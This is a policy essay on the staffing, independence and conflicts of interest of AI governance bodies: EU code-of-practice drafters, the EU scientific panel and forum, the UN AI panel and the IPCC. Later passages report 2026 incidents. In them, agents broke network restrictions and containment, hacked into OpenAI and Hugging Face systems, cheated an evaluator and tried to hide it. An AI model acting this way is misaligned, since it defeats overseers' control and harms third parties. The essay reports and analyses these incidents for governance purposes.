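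The missing minutes are harder to defend. The European Commission promised in its original call for participants to keep the workshops transparent by giving minutes to everyone in the plenary, and it repeated the promise in December 2024. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received them. The workshops gave companies private access, and minutes would have let a rights group see what Google asked for there and answer it in the next round of comments.

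In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) made the more serious charge that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. This was an opinion piece, but Nemitz had been a director at the Commission and had retired that year.

Companies made the opposite complaint. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true by number of organisations. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and the US government's mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the code. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including its rapporteur Brando Benifei, wrote that the drafts were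 weakening the Act.

The chairs said little in public about who had more access. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible and needed more time for consultation.

The companies' strongest means of influence was that they could refuse to sign, which a count of organisations doesn't capture. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke", so its authors wanted to give them enough to get them to sign. This reversed the position on JTC 21, where companies wanted the Commission to cite a standard and it could refuse. The Commission could fall back on its power under the Act to give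 a code general validity, which Nemitz and Oueslati urged it to use if necessary. But if the Commission measured success by signatures, its bargaining position was weak, however independent the thirteen authors were.

### The consultants who sorted the comments

To support the drafting, the AI Office also hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies and named it a partner of the year in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying corporate members of the think tank.

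*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the two consultancies. The conflict-of-interest rules for these contractors are easy to find, unlike those for the chairs. The tender barred organisations with conflicting interests that might harm their work, and bidders had to state whether they had a conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that business ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Wavestone would not say what it did for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy.

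Insiders said that the consortium organised meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. With hundreds of submissions to consider in three weeks, the thirteen chairs would have depended heavily on summaries, and whoever wrote them could influence which objections the chairs noticed. No one has shown that the consultants slanted anything. Still, those who designed the process took care to keep industry from drafting the code, and they might have applied the same care to the consultants who handled the comments.

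### After the drafters left

The working groups ended on the day the code came out. The first draft had already made the AI Office responsible for reviewing the code, and the office could encourage updates as the technology changed. In February 2026 the office set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to help them apply the code consistently. The compliance briefing *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

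At its fourth meeting, in July 2026, the taskforce discussed how to monitor models after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. It also discussed clauses that let a company take more risk if a competitor releases something unsafe. The AI Office insisted that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. The academics and campaigners who argued over the drafts are not members of the taskforce, even though it now discusses substantive questions like these.

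It is difficult to tell from outside how much of the drafters' knowledge the AI Office kept. Its own staff ran every round, and it has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But in October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret one of the code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study relies on the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of the text. Lawyers normally interpret rules this way, and an author's private intentions are not binding. Even so, companies needed that guidance fifteen months after the code was published, and the working groups that could have revised the wording no longer existed.

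The code may also depart from the Act in places. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code excuses companies from keeping some energy data that the Act requires. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to clarify.

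Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, little more than one person for each signatory (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, critics were attacking the pace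 and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The AI Office has so few staff that it needs outside evaluators, and it has started to define who qualifies. In July 2026 it presented a system for scoring them on skill and on independence from the provider's management, finances and operations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal. The office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating such models, so some were probably commenting on criteria that would later apply to themselves. Strict criteria would exclude evaluators who depend on the companies, but they would also leave fewer to choose from and make it easier for a company to say that it had found nobody suitable.

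A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. They would have access to internal models, staff and documents that no visiting tester sees, but they would also spend months among the people whose work they are judging. The European Commission's *Call for participants* suggests cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators as possible safeguards.

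## The EU scientific panel and its advisory forum

On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed two bodies to advise it, two months before it could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A scientific panel of 60 experts focuses on those models. An advisory forum of 174 members covers the whole Act, including the standards JTC 21 is writing. The forum's members come from industry, universities and civil society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

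During the drafting of the code of practice, companies and campaigners fought over access to the same thirteen experts. For enforcement, the EU has put experts on a scientific panel and interested parties in a separate advisory forum. Panel members must be independent of AI providers, while forum members may openly represent an interest. But many experts on frontier models who don't work for a developer still test models for developers, and it is not clear under the rules whether they count as independent.

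### The panel's powers

The panel's most important power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel must have reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Members can start work on an alert without a request from the AI Office.

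The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. A simple majority of the panel's members, 31 of the 60, must support an alert. The AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to demand information from the provider, evaluate the model, ask for measures to reduce the risk, or close the alert without acting. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when it receives that information. The regulation does not oblige the AI Office to explain a decision not to act.

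It does have to give reasons when it refuses the panel's other main request, for information from a provider. The panel itself cannot compel a company to hand over documents. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, first needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must then show that the task would fail without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. If the AI Office agrees after considering the company's trade secrets, the Commission sends the request. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read the reply. If the panel voted on an alert that relied on such documents, the other 57 members would have to trust their three colleagues' account of the contents.

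The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

The Commission appoints the panel's members, decides whether to renew their terms and assigns the rapporteurs. It also appoints the chair and vice-chair, on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the secretariat. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but they depend on the Commission for reappointment.

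Pay creates a similar problem. The Commission reimburses travel for all members but pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Members earn nothing for preparing an alert on their own initiative, although this is the most independent thing the panel can do. In practice, they need an employer who will let them spend working time on it.

### Sixty seats

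Candidates for the scientific panel needed a PhD or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation and the measurement of computing power.

The regulation also sets quotas by nationality. Each EU member state should have between one and three nationals on the panel, and so should Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not the EU. The minimum holds only if a qualified person from the country applies and the panel can still cover the necessary subjects. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries.

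The European Commission's list of members closely reflects these rules. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have the maximum of three, while fourteen states have one each. Liechtenstein has none. Forty-nine members come from the EU or the EEA, one more than the minimum. Only four are American or British, although most of the leading developers are in those two countries or have large offices there.

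The panel probably loses less expertise to the quotas than these figures suggest, because the quotas are based on nationality rather than place of work. Mantas Mazeika, one of the two Lithuanians, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit (CAIS, 2026). The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who count as outsiders because they are nationals of Egypt, Ukraine and China. The quotas also achieve less representation than they appear to, because members may not know how courts, hospitals or companies in their country of nationality use AI.

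Most members work in universities, and some of them know each other well. Ten belong to one European research network, according to ELLIS (2026). According to the University of Cambridge, the panel includes three current and two former members of one of its research centres, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Some clustering is unavoidable in a small field, but it becomes a weakness if members share assumptions about which risks matter.

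At least four of the thirteen people who led the drafting of the code of practice are also on the panel: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Céline Castets-Renard and Markus Anderljung. Their appointment preserves some of the knowledge that the AI Office might have lost when the working groups ended. It also means they may advise on enforcing a text they wrote, and people are not always the best judges of whether their own rules work.

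Members serve for two years, and the regulation allows "renewals" without setting a maximum, so a member could stay indefinitely. The chair and vice-chair are limited to one renewal. All 60 terms began together, and a replacement serves only the rest of the departing member's term, so all the terms end together in 2028. The Commission could then keep the whole panel or replace all of it.

Qualified applicants whom the Commission did not appoint went on a reserve list, which lasts as long as the panel's term. If a member takes a job at an AI company, the Commission can dismiss that member and appoint someone it has already vetted. This makes the independence rule easier to enforce, provided people on the list have the same specialist skills.

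### Who counts as independent

Under Article 10 of the regulation, an expert must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider during the term if this "could affect" the expert's independence. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) left out that condition and required candidates to have no job or contract with any provider from the moment they applied.

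A literal reading of the call would exclude nearly everyone. Under the Act, a provider is broadly anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name, so even a professor who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. The words "which could affect" allow the Commission to ignore such contracts, but also to decide which other contracts matter.

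Each candidate also had to submit a declaration of interest. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can refuse the appointment or keep the member out of particular meetings, drafts or votes. The guidance on the form says that a declared interest is not automatically a conflict. The two sets of rules treat common ties to an AI company differently:

| Tie to an AI company | Rule on jobs and contracts | Declaration of interest |
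|---|---|---|
| Current job there | Barred | Must declare |
| Personal contract, such as paid red-teaming | Barred by the call; barred by the regulation if it could affect independence | Must declare |
| Job at an organisation that the company pays to test its models | Not mentioned | Probably declarable as research support |
| Job at an organisation that tests models unpaid but receives free access or computing credits | Not mentioned | Probably declarable as non-monetary support |
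| Former job there | Allowed | Must declare if within the past five years |
| Shares | Not mentioned | Must declare above €10,000 or 5 percent of votes |

The rows on evaluation organisations are relevant to several members. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, which has declined payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits. Such arrangements do not break the rule on contracts, because the organisation, not the expert, is party to the agreement. This distinction is more convincing for a junior employee than for a founder, who has to worry about securing the organisation's next agreement.

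Non-profit evaluators can be less independent than commercial ones. Even an evaluator that charges no fee depends on developers for access. A non-profit whose reputation depends on early access to models from two companies may be more reluctant to offend either company than a commercial firm with twenty clients would be to offend one client.

The declaration form distinguishes between a "legal entity", which is a business or an institution with significant commercial funding, and a "body", which is a governmental, international or non-profit organisation. Its employment question covers paid work only at legal entities, but unpaid posts at both. Read strictly, the question requires a member to declare an unpaid post at a philanthropically funded evaluator, but not a salaried one. This looks like careless drafting, and the member's CV or another answer would normally reveal the salaried job.

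Evaluators can also have a conflict of interest even when they have no reason to please a developer. The panel helps the AI Office develop methods for testing models, so members who work for evaluation organisations may advise on whether their employer's methods become the accepted ones. The European Commission's proposed scoring system for external evaluators is stricter than the panel's rules in one respect, because it also considers an organisation's financial independence from providers. An organisation could score badly on financial independence while its director sat on the panel.

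Former company staff face no cooling-off period. Miles Brundage, for example, left OpenAI in October 2024, less than a year before applications closed. Former staff may know how a company decides that a model is ready for release, which outsiders rarely see. They may also still own shares, which they must declare above a certain value. Many are still bound by confidentiality agreements, which are contracts with a provider, so the strictest reading of the call could exclude people who have taken no money from a company for years.

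The regulation also does not stop members from joining a provider the day after their term ends, though they must keep what they learned confidential. They can discuss a job with a provider while still advising on its models, unless the Commission treats the discussions as a conflict of interest.

### Strict or lenient

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued for a strict approach to conflicts of interest before the Commission had written the regulation. In a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, ICCL warned that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL suggested that experts with conflicts could sit on the advisory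 forum instead.

ICCL also gave the practical reason that it expected AI providers to challenge EU decisions over the impartiality of the experts involved, as a drug company had done successfully earlier in 2024. This risk is serious because a provider that faces restrictions after an alert has a strong incentive to search the declarations of the members who voted for that alert.

A more lenient commentary in Tech Policy Press, published four months after the call, argued that the best people in AI often have links with industry through research grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work. It argued that these links need not be a problem if a decent number of members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. It also argued for members in their twenties and thirties who were helping to shape frontier AI, rather than "a panel of retirees".

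Article 68 of the AI Act says that "the experts" must be impartial and objective, and Article 10 of the regulation applies to each of them, so it is not quite enough for the panel to be impartial as a group. The panel also does much of its work in teams of three. If a rapporteur has a conflict of interest, having dozens of colleagues without one outside the team does little to offset it.

But Article 68 also tells the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest, which suggests that the law expects some panel members to have them. ICCL was confident that the Commission could easily find enough excellent academics with no conflicts. That may be true of AI research in general, but it is much less likely for the testing of unreleased models, because developers control who gets that experience.

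It is better to admit evaluators and former staff but keep them off tasks that concern companies with which they or their employers have close ties. The Commission has to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, and a panel of 60 can spare a few people each time. Researchers have studied how much such ties influence votes on medical advisory committees, which have a much longer record.

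Excluding members with ties to a company would make it harder to issue an alert about that company's models. The regulation requires a majority of the panel's members, apparently including those who do not vote, so abstaining would have the same effect as voting no. If ten members stood aside from an alert about an OpenAI model, 31 of the remaining 50 (62 percent) would have to support it. The panel could reduce the problem through its rules of procedure, which may let members vote by "silence procedure", where those who do not object normally count as agreeing.

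The Commission publishes members' biographies and declarations, whereas the public cannot find out who employs most of JTC 21's experts. But the Commission takes technical steps to keep the declarations out of search engines, so people who search for a member's name may never learn that the declaration exists.

### The incidents of 2026

The panel soon had to deal with companies that some of its members knew well. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into outside systems (Fortune, 2026). By October, the Commission was looking into incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The doubt is understandable, since the Act regulates models on the EU market and a company may be testing one that it has not released.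 But an analysis summarised earlier in the year by The EU AI Act Newsletter argued that the Act covers a model's whole life, including the period before release, if the company plans to offer it in the EU.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor the models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Virkkunen said publicly the same day that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The experts therefore had little time to change the Commission's public position.

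Panel members had more influence on the questions the AI Office asked. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members contributed to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, one of the subjects of the October meeting. That overlap suggests the panel had some effect, although the AI Office's staff could have thought of the question themselves.

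In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, three think tanks complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers say about themselves. They asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Panel members from evaluation organisations have the skills to check such claims, but their ties to the companies are also the most likely to be a problem.

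The Commission's accounts of these meetings do not mention a qualified alert or whether any members recused themselves from the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. An alert would have added little, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents. The power to issue alerts would matter more if members noticed a danger that the office had missed or did not want to pursue.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed what their initial work should cover in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The AI Office presented its priorities and invited members to suggest others.

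### A forum for everyone else

More than 700 organisations and individuals applied to join the advisory forum, and the European Commission chose 174 members. They serve for two years and can renew once, whereas ordinary members of the expert panel have no term limit. This difference makes sense if expertise is harder to find than stakeholder opinion, but it also means that the same experts could stay while the people best placed to question them have to leave.

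The forum has five permanent members: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Standardisation is one of the forum's subjects, so the associations responsible for the AI standards will be present when it discusses why those standards are late. Their presence could help other members get answers or make them less willing to criticise.

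The forum lacks the panel's special powers to issue qualified alerts and to ask the Commission to obtain documents from a provider. It gives opinions, recommendations and written contributions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before the appointments, 35 organisations and researchers from civil society urged the AI Office to prioritise setting up the forum, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

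The forum elected two co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents non-commercial views. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-powered analytics, represents commercial ones. With two chairs, neither side can speak for the whole forum, whatever its share of the seats. The Commission's description of the forum does not break down its membership by sector, so it does not show whether industry has a majority, as it probably does on JTC 21's national committees.

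Dividing views into commercial and non-commercial also hides differences between companies. A small firm that builds on another company's frontier model may want the developer to disclose more about the model, and it may agree with a rights group on that point more than with the developer.

So far the forum has had less to do than the panel. It adopted its rules of procedure at the November meeting, after the panel had already helped with the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Members then split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents, which the AI Office had proposed as possible subjects for advice. Thematic subgroups will do part of the forum's work, which may again favour organisations with many specialists to send.

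## The United Nations panel and the climate panel it resembles

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the United Nations' counterpart to the EU's scientific panel, but it cannot send a regulator a formal alert or ask for a company's documents. Its 40 members summarise existing research on AI for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done for climate science since 1988. The AI panel is still in its first term, but the IPCC has changed its authors and leaders several times, so it offers some evidence of how a scientific panel can take in new people without losing the knowledge of those who leave.

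### One term for everyone

The founding resolution, A/RES/79/325, appoints all 40 members for three-year terms in a personal capacity (UN General Assembly, 2025). No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The resolution has no rule on reappointment, so it does not limit how many terms a member may serve. It also has no procedure for replacing a member who resigns.

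Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, nor does it specify what should happen if a member has a conflict. It allows employees of AI companies to serve, and the panel includes a Google DeepMind researcher, whose job would rule them out of the EU's panel.

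The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, and about one in 65 got a seat. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Secretary-General António Guterres described this as an independent review. He then recommended 40 candidates to the General Assembly. The criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and geographical and gender balance, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees.

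The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, also reported a US complaint about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his post at a state-owned bank. The United Kingdom voted in favour and urged the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

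All 40 terms began on 12 February 2026 and end on 11 February 2029. The Assembly could then keep all the members or replace them all, as the European Commission could with its own panel in 2028. New members would have little time to learn, because the panel must produce a report every year. The first members met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in a review planned for 2027, so it could add rules on reappointment before the terms end.

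### Who the forty are

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* gives each member's nationality and a biography of two or three sentences. The counts below group members by nationality, using the UN's five regional groups, and by the main employer in their biography. A professor who also runs a start-up counts as a professor unless the biography lists the company first.

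Fifteen members are nationals of countries in the group the UN calls "Western European and other States", which includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. Ten are from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The members have 37 nationalities between them, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members each.

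The panel's geographic spread is wide, but nationality somewhat overstates it, as on the EU's panel. Eight of the 25 members from outside the Western group hold university posts in Western Europe or North America, including half of the African members. Rita Orji of Nigeria, for example, is a professor in Canada, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton.

| Main employer | Members |
|---|---|
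| University | 26 |
| Company | 7 |
| Public research body or national AI programme | 3 |
| Non-profit or news organisation | 2 |
| Not named in the biography | 2 |

The seven company members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, the Russian bank Sberbank, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS. CoastGIS's chief executive, Awa Bousso Dramé, serves in a personal capacity under the resolution. At least three of the academics have also founded companies. The limit of two members per affiliation prevents any one company from filling the panel but does not cap the total number of company members.

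Hands-on experience with frontier models is much rarer. Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, is the only member whose biography describes work on frontier AI at a company that develops it. Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind, could be counted as a second, although her biography emphasises healthcare, imaging and robotics. A looser count might reach six by including Leslie Teo, who leads the development of SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia, and the members from Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank. None of the biographies mentions testing an unreleased frontier model for a developer or a government.

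Biographies this short will omit some experience, and much AI research can be done outside frontier companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, did some of the research on which today's models depend. But the panel seems to have made a poor trade by accepting the loss of independence that comes with company employees, since most of the employees it chose work on applications or governance. The EU's panel excludes company employees but has members from Apollo Research and METR who have tested frontier models themselves.

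### Judging models from outside

The resolution asks the panel to synthesise existing research, so the panel depends on others to run good tests and publish the results. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) acknowledged that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. It added that outsiders need deeper access to closed models to check some promising methods, such as reading a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty.

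Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the report relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. For instance, it used benchmark scores without explaining how it had corrected for their origin. The objection is fair, although developers' evidence and independent evidence are not clearly separate. The report's figures for FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, come from Epoch AI, a research group that does not build frontier models, but OpenAI paid for the test's development.

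The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, is a better example of what the panel can do. It covers agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

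The members had no special access to the agents. They worked from the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research, and could judge from these whether the accounts agreed, how the behaviour compared with earlier laboratory findings, and which conclusions went too far. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that stopping this incident does not show that people can control more capable agents. The brief does not predict severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as reassurance. The members were able to make this useful judgement without access to a model's internals.

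The panel could not have found the incident, though. Hugging Face was a victim and had its own reasons to speak up. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, the panel would have depended on OpenAI to disclose it. The panel also cannot determine how often such incidents happen, since companies may not report them all, and it cannot confirm a developer's claim that an unreleased model is safe. A panel member with testing experience would know which questions to ask, but METR obtained the evidence because it had access.

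Access matters less for other subjects. Anyone can test a released model in Yoruba or study what happens when clinics use it. In November the panel published a second brief, on what countries need to benefit from AI. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network, reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages and that users can sometimes bypass the models' safeguards more easily in those languages. It adds that countries can check how models perform in their own languages by using test sets developed with native speakers. On this subject, the panel's geographical range is a form of expertise. China had urged the panel in February to make the subject a priority, but the members might well have chosen it anyway.

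### Independent of whom?

In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, attributes the resolution's lack of detail to a dispute over government influence on the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say over nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for such influence. Unable to agree on detailed principles, the governments adopted a vague text and left the panel to write its own procedures.

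Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but then appointed four people whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. They also hesitated to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, and asked instead for support from across the UN system. In practice, the office coordinates the secretariat, which also has members from two other agencies. The office had already helped review candidates for the panel. The UN states that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the panel's findings.

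The panel's funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the July report gave no amounts or conditions for this funding and no declarations of individual members' interests, but they stressed that this was not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a job at the company, and the panel had just published a brief that was unflattering to OpenAI. Published declarations of interests would let readers judge such ties.

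This matters more because the report presents a "broad consensus" and notes that members need not endorse every point, but does not identify where they disagreed. Readers cannot tell whether an employee of Meta or Google disputed a finding about companies like theirs, or whether colleagues softened it to win that person's agreement. Tucker and colleagues recommended that the panel publish competing views, declarations of interest and rules on when members must stand aside.

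### A report with a permanent chair

The International AI Safety Report began earlier than the UN panel and has a simpler structure. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to a UK government notice about the report's expert advisers, *International AI Safety Report*. About thirty countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), nominated the advisers, who comment on drafts and advise the chair. A separate team of researchers writes the text. The project's original rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), called for an open and publicly known process, subject to government confidentiality.

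This arrangement separates representation from authorship. A country can have an adviser without a national who can write about a topic such as the monitoring of AI agents. The chair can choose writers for what they know. But this gives one person, the chair, a great deal of influence over who writes and how the team settles disputes.

The team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates between the full reports. Bengio chaired every edition and now also co-chairs the UN panel. Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera were the leading writers of the first full report, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl of the second. Some specialist writers, including Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, contributed to both. The chair and returning writers provide experience, and other writers bring newer knowledge, but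 the chair's assumptions also carry over from one edition to the next.

### How the climate panel renews itself

The IPCC changes its chair as well as many of its authors. Its member governments elect a bureau of scientists to lead each round of reports. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau selects them for a balance of expertise, region, gender and experience. The authors write and revise the reports over several years. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues regard as the IPCC's most serious independence problem.

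For its fifth assessment, the IPCC chose 831 experts in 2010, and more than 60 percent of them were new to its work. For the sixth, in 2018, it chose 721 from 2,858 nominees, and 53 percent were new. Each round still included more than 300 people who had served before, so a newcomer could expect to work beside somebody who knew how to assess a contested body of evidence and respond to thousands of review comments.

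Regional participation rose over the same period. Experts from developing countries and former communist economies made up 37 percent of the team for the fifth assessment and 44 percent for the sixth. They make up about half of the team for the seventh, whose writing began in 2025. The UN's AI panel was designed to start at that level, which the IPCC took decades to reach. Of the AI panel's 40 members, 20 come from outside the Western group, not counting those from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Latvia and Poland. However, a share of seats does not measure whose drafts reach the final text or who has paid time to write.

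The limits on office holders followed a scandal over the IPCC's fourth assessment, which had wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2010, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council recommended limiting the chair and the heads of the working groups to one assessment each, to bring in fresh approaches. It considered two terms, or about twelve years, too long in such a dynamic and contested field. It also called for a conflict-of-interest policy. In 2011, governments accepted one term in the same post as the normal limit for these leaders, but allowed themselves to grant extensions.

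The rule limits only repeat terms "in the same post", so it is closer to compulsory rotation than to a term limit on membership. Rajendra Pachauri, who was already in his second term, stayed as chair until 2015. His successor, Hoesung Lee, had been a vice-chair, and Jim Skea, who succeeded Lee in 2023, had just finished leading a working group. Nobody holds the top job for long, and each successor already knows the organisation. An insider can also spend decades moving between posts, so the rule opens the leadership to outsiders less than it first appears to.

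The AI panel has no such limit for its co-chairs. It could easily adopt the IPCC's rule, since it has 40 members to choose from. The IPCC's record also suggests that a panel can take in a majority of newcomers at once and still function, provided enough experienced people remain. That record does not support replacing all 40 members in 2029.

The difference in pace also limits the comparison. An IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years, according to Oweke. If half the authors are new each cycle, about 8 percent of the team is replaced per year. Replacing the whole AI panel every three years would mean 33 percent a year, about four times as fast. But AI expertise also goes out of date faster. The July report records that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. A member who last worked closely with frontier models before that rise may be skilled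 at weighing evidence but know little about what current models can do.

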